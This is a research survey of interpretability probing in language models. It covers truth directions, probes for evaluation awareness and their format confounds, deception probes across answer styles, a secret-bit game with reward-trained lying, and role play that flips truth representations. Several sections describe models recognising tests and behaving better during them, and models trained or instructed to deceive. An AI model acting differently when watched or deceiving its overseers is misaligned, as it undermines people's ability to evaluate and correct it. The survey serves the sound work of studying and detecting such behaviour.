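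Ying and colleagues explain how directions can look perpendicular and still transfer. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, but ordinary cosine similarity counts every direction equally. They replace it with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Take the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure gives (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98. The probes differ only in a coordinate that barely varies, so they score texts almost identically.

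In Llama-3.3-70B, the new measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts, and if one probe is nearly perfect on those texts, any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The comparison shows that low cosine similarity is poor evidence against transfer. A probe trained on truths by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the cosine similarity between its direction and the one for empirical facts was close to zero.

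Ying and colleagues propose instead that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, which they call the truthfulness spectrum. They mainly used true and false claims of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each type has about 1,200 claims, except ethical, which has 4,000. They also added sycophantic lies and several scenarios, such as insider trading, in which a model has a reason to deceive.

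To find general directions, the researchers applied INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, to all the types together. The first direction classified every type well, with accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across types. After removing these, they could still find directions that were accurate for one type and close to chance on the others.

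They also used LEACE to erase the truth signal for one type at a time. New probes still worked perfectly on the types they were trained on, but now transferred to some of the remaining types and failed on others. This suggests that some of the truth signal is shared by several types but not all.

The number of directions matters less than how they behave, because five general directions may not be five separate representations of truth. A classifier's weights usually do not point in the same direction as the difference between the class averages. Projecting out the weights' direction therefore leaves part of that difference behind, and the next classifier can find the same signal again along a perpendicular direction.

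A steering test in Llama-3.1-8B raises another doubt about the general direction. On 1,024 factual questions, most type-specific directions slightly increased the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones that a probe can read but the model does not use.

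### What the results have in common

| Change | Probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, punctuation, Yoda order (wording) | Refitted | Grows with perplexity in most models |
| Translation (language) | Refitted | Larger than perplexity predicts |
| Negation (meaning) | Refitted | None in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Negation (meaning) | Frozen | Ranking reversed in early layers, good transfer in middle ones |
| Small talk after the claim (format) | Frozen | Large, but much smaller with a closing request |
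| Question about correctness (task) | Frozen | Large for arithmetic at some layers, brief for simple facts |
| Another type of truth (content) | Frozen | Small among the five main types; AUROC about 0.55 on sycophantic lies |
| Another set of questions (content) | Frozen | Small among trivia sets, large for most other pairs |
| Rewritten medical facts (register) | Frozen | 0.095 in AUROC |
| Rewritten medical facts (register) | Refitted | About 0.045 in AUROC |

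In many cases where frozen probes fail, the truth signal is still intact. Reading from a later layer restores transfer under negation, adding a closing request largely restores it after small talk, and training the probe on the missing type of content restores it for sycophantic lies. The losses that remain after refitting mostly involve text that is harder for the model to process. The high-perplexity clinical notes in the medical study fit this pattern.

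The first of three remaining conflicts concerns language. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in German, but refitted probes lost accuracy on machine-translated French and Spanish. Poor translations or the choice of layer could explain the difference.

Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models handled negation better in Bao and colleagues' experiments, but *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found the steepest losses in Llama-3.1-70B, which passed Bao and colleagues' negation test on all six topics. Bao and colleagues read layer 33 of that model, which is in the range of layers the other study skipped.

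The hardest conflict to resolve is whether a general truth direction exists before anyone trains a probe to find it. Ying and colleagues found one that worked on every type of truth in the training data. Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than separate probes. But performance dropped substantially when they left the target task out of the training data, and no combination of the other tasks' directions made up the loss. A sum of task-specific directions would produce the same results. However, such a sum cannot explain why a probe trained on only one of Ying and colleagues' five main types works well on the other four, unless the directions are related. Ying and colleagues' main probes also classify claims the researchers supplied, while Azizian and colleagues' probes classify answers the model produced. Neither experiment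 varied register, so even a direction that covers every type of truth could depend on how the claims are phrased.

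## Which probing results turned out to depend on format or framing?

Researchers have re-examined probes for whether a model represents that it is being tested, whether it is deceiving someone, and whether information is true. Many of the original results changed when they varied the prompts' layout, framing or instructions. Register seems to have had less effect, although only two of the studies varied it.

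### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it than after release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

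A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes trained to separate testing from deployment in Llama-3.3-70B generalised to real prompts of both kinds. But the test prompts for such probes usually come from benchmarks, where many questions have lettered answer options, and the ordinary prompts come from records of people chatting with a model. The two sets differ in format, topic, length and register as well as purpose, so a probe could separate them just by detecting the lettered options.

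Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with four groups of prompts:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | User requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogue reasoning | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

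The standard probe learned from only two of these groups, the benchmark questions and the original user requests. There were 1,076 prompts in each, with matching lengths. A second probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Both used the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of each group that they labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
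|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogue lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels depended almost entirely on format, and the results were nearly the same at the other layers. Small details of the layout also mattered. Some of the first rewrites accidentally included an answer, and the probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of that set "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to about 95 percent.

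DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the user requests in an impersonal academic tone but kept them free-form. The standard probe labelled almost none of these "evaluation". When the rewrite changed both tone and format, the probe labelled 88 to 91 percent "evaluation", slightly fewer than when only the format changed. The confound was therefore format, and this is one of the few experiments that compare format directly with register. But the percentages count only the prompts that crossed the probe's threshold, so a formal tone could have raised the scores without pushing them over it.

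### What did the repaired probe learn?

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, because it classified reformatted user requests correctly. But the probe may instead have learned to recognise the typical subjects of ShareGPT requests. All the "ordinary use" prompts came from ShareGPT, whether or not DeepSeek had rewritten them, and all the "evaluation" prompts came from four benchmarks, so purpose and source were perfectly confounded. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so a probe that relied on subject matter would have done just as well.

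This explanation is more plausible because the probe labelled all the dialogue lines "evaluation", even though the opening line of a conversation contains little to show that it belongs to a test. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the other prompts, since Devbunova matched lengths only for the two groups in the standard comparison.

Results on other benchmarks support the same conclusion. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". The model may have represented these prompts as real requests, in which case a probe for how the model represents a prompt would be right to reject them. However, a probe for whether a prompt actually comes from a test should have caught at least some.

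*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test how well models could identify evaluations when asked. Across 32 runs with different models and settings, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.491 on these prompts, because it tended to label anything in benchmark format an evaluation. So the repaired probe was detecting something that the same model could not use when asked for a judgement, which could be knowledge about testing or just a trace of the prompts' source.

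Nayan and colleagues also trained probes, which kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even where the models' own judgements fell below chance. They take this as evidence of a representation that survives changes of wording. However, rewriting a prompt usually leaves its topic unchanged, so these probes might also rely on the prompt's source.

A better test would train the probe on some collections and test it on others, with several collections in each of the four groups. An even stronger test would use the same kinds of task for testing and deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does this for models' own judgements, using real tasks from the institute's internal use of the coding assistant Claude Code. The comparison separates suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the test environment. Until someone makes a similar comparison with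 probes, it is unclear whether evaluation awareness survived Devbunova's control.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the task text identical and change only the framing prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The direction separated benchmark prompts from user chats in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But there are many ways to tell a model that it is being tested, and this method does not specify which to use.

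*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much the choice of framing matters. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same task text inside each. The difference of means for each pair gave a direction. Noël then took 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment from a published dataset and used each direction to separate the two classes.

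The score was the one that earlier studies had used, the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. A score of 0.2 therefore means an AUROC of either 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 pairs. In all three, the evaluation framing describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and only the framing for ordinary use differs:

| Model size | Agent partway through a job | Service behind an app | Private chat |
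|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.242 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| 3 billion | 0.189 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| 7 billion | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Correlation with log size | +0.94 | −0.02 | −0.82 |

Larger models seem more aware of testing with the agent framing but less aware with the private chat framing. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

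Each pair's trend was fairly stable, although a correlation over four models may look like noise. When Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts in half, the trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, though positive trends were more common there.

This matters because two earlier studies disagree about the effect of size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness increases with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models, in which awareness tended to decrease with size. Both correlations fall within the range that Noël obtained by changing only the framing. The two studies also used mostly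 different models, so they might disagree even with identical prompts.

### The directions behind the scores

The directions also depend on the framings used to estimate them. Estimating a direction from the same pair of framings on two separate halves of the task texts gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, a clear difference that the choice of texts doesn't explain.

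About 27 percent of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings, 40 percent was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32 percent was specific to the framing for ordinary use. Two directions with no framing in common would therefore have a cosine of about 0.27, and two with the same evaluation framing would have a cosine of about 0.67. In an average over all 36 pairs, the common part would make up about 70 percent of the squared length. However, the common part could include things other than testing, such as being watched by people.

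The three pairs that Noël prints in full all use similar prose, written as instructions to the model. They differ in the model's job, the audience and what happens to the model's answers. The confound is therefore framing, and the experiment doesn't show whether register has the same effect.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël used variance analysis to find out whether the scores revealed anything stable about the models. There are several reasons why scores might vary:

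- One model might score higher than another under every framing.
- One framing might produce higher scores than another in every model.
- A framing might raise the score of one model and lower that of another.

Only the first kind of variation supports a ranking of the models, and in the Qwen2.5 family it accounted for 0.8 percent of the total. The third kind was much larger, so the ranking changed with the framing.

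It is a bit like a competition in which every judge prefers a different contestant. Asking each judge to watch more performances would not produce agreement, but adding judges would make the average less dependent on any one of them. The reliability of a ranking is

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/kn)

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mf the variance from combinations of model and framing, V_mi the variance from combinations of model and test items, and V_r what remains. The experiment uses k framings and n blocks of test items. A reliability of 1 would mean that a repeat with new framings and items gives the same comparison, and 0.8 is a common minimum.

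With one framing, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because V_mf was 13.4 times as large as V_mi. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still below the usual minimum. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models really differ as much as their published scores suggest. But those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023.

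The 0.8 percent figure comes from four models in one family, but the corresponding figures were 3.2 percent for Qwen3 and 13.1 percent for OLMo-2. It also depends on how different Noël's chosen framings are from one another. In all three families, however, combinations of model and framing accounted for more variance than the models did.

Results also depended on details of the analysis. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, that differed in details such as which tokens to average. When Noël added the choice of version to the analysis, it accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point, a change in how a file stored line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

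### A direction with no information about testing

To see how much of a published score could arise without any evaluation awareness, Noël built directions that contained no information about it. The starting point was Manek's published set of 204 questions, each in two versions with opposite answer letters. The original direction is the average difference between the activations of the two versions, a_i and b_i. Noël gave each difference a random sign:

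d = (1/n) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i), where s_i is +1 or −1

The random signs remove the systematic contrast between the two versions but leave the questions, model and scoring method unchanged. Across four models and two prompt formats, these control directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190 and the controls averaged 0.203 and 0.220.

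The control directions do well because the test prompts are easy to separate. The "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real requests. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.993, partly because words such as "choices" identified the first group. Classes this different are at least slightly separated along many directions. Random directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, and picking the best of several dozen layers raises the score further.

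Noël does not conclude that models lack evaluation awareness. Some published scores exceeded the control by at least two standard deviations, but which models passed depended on the prompt format. The claim that awareness grows with size also held under a weaker correction, which accounted only for choosing the best layer. That correction reduced the correlation from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the random-sign control on the 15 models behind that correlation.

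Steering gives some evidence that a direction built from framings is related to testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, adding the direction to activations made models talk more about being in a test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the direction comes from prompts that contain the word "evaluator", so it may just make models more likely to mention evaluators. So no general direction for evaluation awareness has yet been shown to work when the framing changes.

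### Deception probes in eight styles

Kumar's study of deception probes, which often failed when Gemma 3 models answered in a new style, is closer to a test of register. The table shows the AUROCs of probes trained on plain answers and then frozen, for 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it also includes scores from a later experiment that used layer 34 instead of layer 27:

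| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B, layer 27 | 27B, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 | 0.876 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 | 0.989 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 | 0.895 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 | 0.902 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 | 1.000 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 | 0.998 |
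| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 | 0.889 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 | 0.793 |
| Mean | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 | 0.918 |

Formal academic prose and slang are the closest to registers, while the other styles are more like characters or moods. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on plain answers.

Kumar attributes the low scores to narrow training data and retrains the 4B and 27B probes with four of the styles added. The new probes had mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four styles, which Kumar presents as a recovery from near chance for the 27B model. But the original 27B probe already averaged 0.921 on those four styles at layer 34, so most of the recovery came from the change of layer, and the more varied training data added only about 0.06. The original 4B probe also did much better in the second experiment (for example, 0.993 instead of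 0.542 on robotic answers), and Kumar doesn't explain why.

### How many dimensions does a deception probe need?

Kumar also asked whether one direction is enough to detect deception. To test this, Kumar reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and trained probes on the first few:

| Components used | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
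| 1 | 0.61–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.82–0.96 |
| 5 | 0.91–0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99–1.00 |

Kumar concludes that the models do not represent deception along a single direction, but the results do not support this. A logistic-regression probe scores texts along one direction, given by its weights, however many components it uses. The probes trained on full activations had AUROCs of at least 0.998, so a single direction was enough to separate these answers. The test shows only that this direction is not the one along which the activations vary most, and there is no reason to expect it to be.

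The probe's results on other kinds of lie are a stronger argument against a general deception direction. In the 27B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.460 on answers given in deceptive roles and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Kumar retrained the probes at the best layer for the new data to test whether the choice of layer had caused the low scores, but transfer between the kinds of deception remained poor.

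### Lying, or instructions to lie

The main confound in this study is probably the instruction to lie or be honest. Adding styles to the training data did not remove it, so the new data did no more than the original data to favor probes that detect falsehood.

The probes scored failed lies equally high, which fits this explanation. Failed lies made up 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive answers. Vocabulary does not seem to account for the scores, since a classifier given only the words of the answers had an AUROC of about 0.55 for the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 for the two larger ones. The probes could use more than these words, because the activation at the end of an answer also depends on the prompt.

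In a similar design, Jayabahu instructed the model to lie or be honest, then inserted a response that stated no value and so could not be a lie. Probes still identified which instruction had come before it, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 even on new trials with newly worded instructions. Kumar's probes may therefore be useful for detecting that a model has been instructed to deceive. They handled most changes of style well at a suitable layer, but Kumar's study doesn't show that they detect deception itself.

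### When the truth seemed to disappear

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a model tells the truth to allies and lies to rivals. The reward-trained Gemma-2-9B still represented the truth, although a probe trained on ally trials suggested otherwise, with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The probe's scores followed the prescribed answer, which matches the truth on every ally trial but not on rival trials, so the low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

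Another possible confound is the symbol the model is about to print, such as "0" or "1", which a probe could detect. Jayabahu therefore gave the model a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and changed the letters on every trial. This version produced the AUROC of 0.006. A preference for one letter cannot explain that result, because the letters had almost no correlation with the prescribed answer. The confound was either the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer, which matched on every rival trial.

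A probe trained on both ally and rival trials ranked new rival trials perfectly from layer 4 to the last layer. It could not have done this with a linear combination of the answer and the listener alone, because the true bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The ally-trained probe also ranked rival trials perfectly in some earlier layers, and its ranking reversed only in later ones.

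The prompt states the bit, so the "truth" that the probe detects may be only a retained copy of one digit. To check this, Jayabahu replaced it with a bit that the model had to work out, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule about which should be longer. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. Probes trained on two sets of question wordings also worked on two others, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

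The direction that decoded a stated bit did not reliably decode an inferred one. In a reward-trained Gemma model, a frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. The bit could therefore still be decoded after the control in both versions of the task, but not reliably with the same direction. Jayabahu also could not use rewards to train a model to deceive rivals reliably about an inferred bit.

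### When refitting creates a difference

Refitting can also make a stable direction look unstable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally trials under one wording, then frozen, had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted to the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs of 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified new ally trials perfectly.

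The refitted probes varied so much because ally trials cannot determine whether a probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer, and a small change in the activations can switch it from one to the other. The same could happen in a register experiment if true claims are also the expected answers in every register. Refitting a probe for each register could then produce large differences between the probes even where the model represents truth in the same way.

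## What happens to claims inside stories, role play and figurative language?

Putting a claim into a story or figure of speech differs from changing its formality because a truth probe's score may rightly change, as with the metformin story. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false of the world, because Holmes never existed, but true in Conan Doyle's stories. "Juliet is the sun" is literally false, but Romeo uses it to convey something else.

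### Three kinds of truth

A sentence can be true of the world or true in a story, and what a speaker means by it can be true even when the words are not. These come apart in some of the following sentences:

| Sentence | In the world | In the story | As the speaker means it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London is in England (in a Holmes story) | True | True | True |
| Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street | False | True | True, as a remark about the stories |
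| Sherlock Holmes lives in Paris | False | False | False |
| Juliet is the sun | False | False | True, if Romeo is right about her |

A probe for truth in the world should give both Holmes sentences the same low score, while a probe for truth in the story should score the Baker Street sentence above the Paris one. Only a probe for what the speaker means should score "Juliet is the sun" highly. Researchers usually train truth probes on plain factual statements, where all three kinds of truth agree, so a probe could have learned any of them.

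Truth in a story also depends on whether the question is asked inside or outside the story. A reader who asks whether Holmes existed wants an answer about the world, but an actor asked the same question on stage should answer in character. The scores of a story-truth probe should therefore change when a model starts playing a part and change back when it stops.

### A truth direction during role play

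Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through several conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half "No", and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a logistic-regression probe on activations at the answer token to separate factual from non-factual answers. Supplying both answers let them score each one regardless of which the model would have chosen.

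The researchers trained their first probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new questions, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. It had probably learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one.

To remove this confound, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day questions to the training set and kept the labels tied to the facts. A probe that followed the expected answer would get these examples wrong, so training favoured a direction that worked on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions during the conversations they wanted to test, which gave the direction a good chance of working there.

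They summarised the results with a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score (before conversion to a probability), a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the non-factual one. A negative margin means that the ranking has reversed overall.

The researchers replayed two conversations as if the model had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but in both conversations it became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations).

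The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage that it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Lampinen and colleagues treat a denial as the factual answer to questions about the model's consciousness, which not everyone would accept. The answers to the chakra questions are less open to dispute, and the model got all of them wrong after the role play. It also did worse on questions about its own identity, perhaps because a character who claims to be a god has a different identity from the model's.

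The margin also reversed when the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. It reversed less strongly in the 12-billion-parameter version and hardly changed in the 4-billion one. In the largest model, the reversal appeared roughly a third of the way through the layers, about where the probe could first detect truth, and persisted in later layers.

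### Which kind of truth did the probe follow?

We would expect these results, including the reversal, from a probe for truth in the story but not from a probe for truth in the world. Chakras have no bearing on whether sound can travel through a vacuum, so the scores for general facts should stay the same. However, small talk weakened truth directions in Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's experiment even though it didn't give the model a new role.

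Two further conversations support this reading. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they are conscious, and the ranking switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. In the other, the researchers extended the chakra conversation with a request to review it for problems and a reply criticising the earlier claims. The margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

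The opposite-day training does not rule out that the probe tracks what is true within a story. On opposite day, the model gives false answers as part of a game, but it doesn't play a character for whom those answers are true. A direction could be unaffected by the game and still track what is true for the current character. It could also track the answer that suits the character, since that is the same as the character's truth in these conversations. Testing a character who knows the truth and lies about it would distinguish these two possibilities.

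The way truth directions arise may explain why context can move them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false, which helped it predict the text that followed. A direction that forms this way partly predicts what kind of text comes next, so a run of false claims could move it. But a general expectation of falsehood would also have lowered the scores for general facts, so the conversation results need a topic-specific explanation.

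### Role play and framed stories

Lampinen and colleagues also tested openly fictional stories. The user asked for a story, the model's turn contained one, and the researchers then asked questions about the story's subject. The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious, but still much less than in the role play.

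The researchers suggest that a model adapts more when the conversation gives it a role than when the pretence is explicit. This also fits the results of a story-truth probe, because the questions come after the story has ended and are about the real world. However, the two conditions also differ in their plots and questions, and each story takes one turn while the role play takes several. A closer comparison would put the same claims into a role play and a story of equal length, and ask each question both "in the story" and "in reality".

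A change of role can also reverse the effect of steering. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction in the activation just before the answer that made "Yes" more likely. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakra questions, but after the chakra role play it pushed the model towards "No". On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects in both settings, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

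### Statements about fictional things

Sentences like those about Holmes can also be used, without a conversation, to test whether models represent familiar fiction as true, false or something else. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) sort statements into true, false and neither, following *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). "Neither" covers statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about invented names that no model should have seen in training, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

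Dies and colleagues used 21 models and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, trained the probe again and measured

retraction rate = true statements accepted before but rejected after / true statements accepted before

They also ran a version without probes, in which they put 100 of the fictional or invented statements into a prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The invented statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, and in the prompting version the retraction rate was often above 50 percent.

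A low retraction rate means that a linear boundary can put fictional statements on the "true" side without moving many real facts off it. It does not show that models represent fiction as true, because the researchers chose the labels and refitted the probe. In the prompting version, an answer of "neither" counts as a retraction, so some models may just have become more cautious after reading a hundred statements about places that do not exist.

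The design also treats statements about a story as "neither", whether they are true or false in that story, because the target is truth in the real world. A more direct test of truth in the story could train a probe on ordinary facts, freeze it, and check whether it ranks "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" above "Sherlock Holmes lives in Paris".

Familiar and invented names probably behave differently because a model has learned something about only the familiar ones. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, matched prompts about real and invented people, subtracted one activation from the other, and used the model's output matrix to find words that matched the difference. For Nikola Tesla, these included "alternating" and "electric". For an invented inventor, only fragments of the name appeared, and the pattern was similar when the names had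 the same number of tokens. Tuomi compared real people with invented ones, but a famous character such as Holmes also has many facts associated with him. The method finds only differences that correspond to words, so it could have missed other information about the invented names.

A model may still associate a false claim with falsehood when the prompt presents it as fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in a field labelled "facts". They then decoded the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate activation would affect the final output. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. After they trained the model on documents that treated the field's contents as true, new false claims in the field produced no more of these words than true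 ones did. They took the untrained model's readings while it processed text that the trained model had written, but they found similar results from the prompt alone.

Sutradhar and Roger also report that models act on false facts more often when the facts are in a narrative style. This need not conflict with the weak effect of framed stories on Gemma, because a field labelled "facts" is almost the opposite of an explicit fictional frame, and a model can act on a claim even if its truth score has not changed.

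### Can a model's story components be separated from what the story says?

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked for parts of a model that respond to narrative. They defined narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5: how prominent the characters are, how clearly the events follow one another, and how vivid the story's world is. They used 13,530 short texts from 18 genres, and a language model had rated each text.

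The researchers searched attention heads, individual neurons and features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers kept every component whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features met this threshold.

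They then removed each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 new texts, which people had rated. The table gives the correlation between this loss and the narrativity of the text:

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

For random sets of the same size, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.07. Removing the selected neurons or features therefore did more damage the more narrative a text was.

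Removing these features also made the models' own writing less like a story. The researchers used pairs of prompts on 90 topics, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Removing all 1,211 of these features from Llama lowered its ratings by 1.53 for characters, 1.20 for events and 1.03 for world building, while removing random features lowered them by at most 0.11. In one example, the researchers removed only the features most closely related to characters and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, and Llama wrote general advice on bicycle repair.

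The random sets are a weak control for the features because they match the selected sets only in size. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most texts, but a feature that correlates strongly with narrativity across thousands of texts is probably active often. Removing frequently active features could do more damage than removing random ones, whatever the features represent. This mismatch may exaggerate the difference in the models' writing, though it does not explain why the damage grows with narrativity.

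Some of the selected features also seem to respond to superficial properties of the text. One Gemma feature, which had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, has the automatic description "punctuation and sentence endings". Other features' descriptions concern emotions, physical settings or sequences of events, so the set mixes form and content.

Meaning and register are hard to separate in stories because narrativity is defined partly by characters and events, which are part of what a story says. The paired prompts hold the topic constant, but a story about a teacher still contains incidents that an explanation leaves out. The three groups of features also overlap in their effects. Removing Llama's character features lowered the event ratings of its stories by 2.02, more than removing the event features did (1.59).

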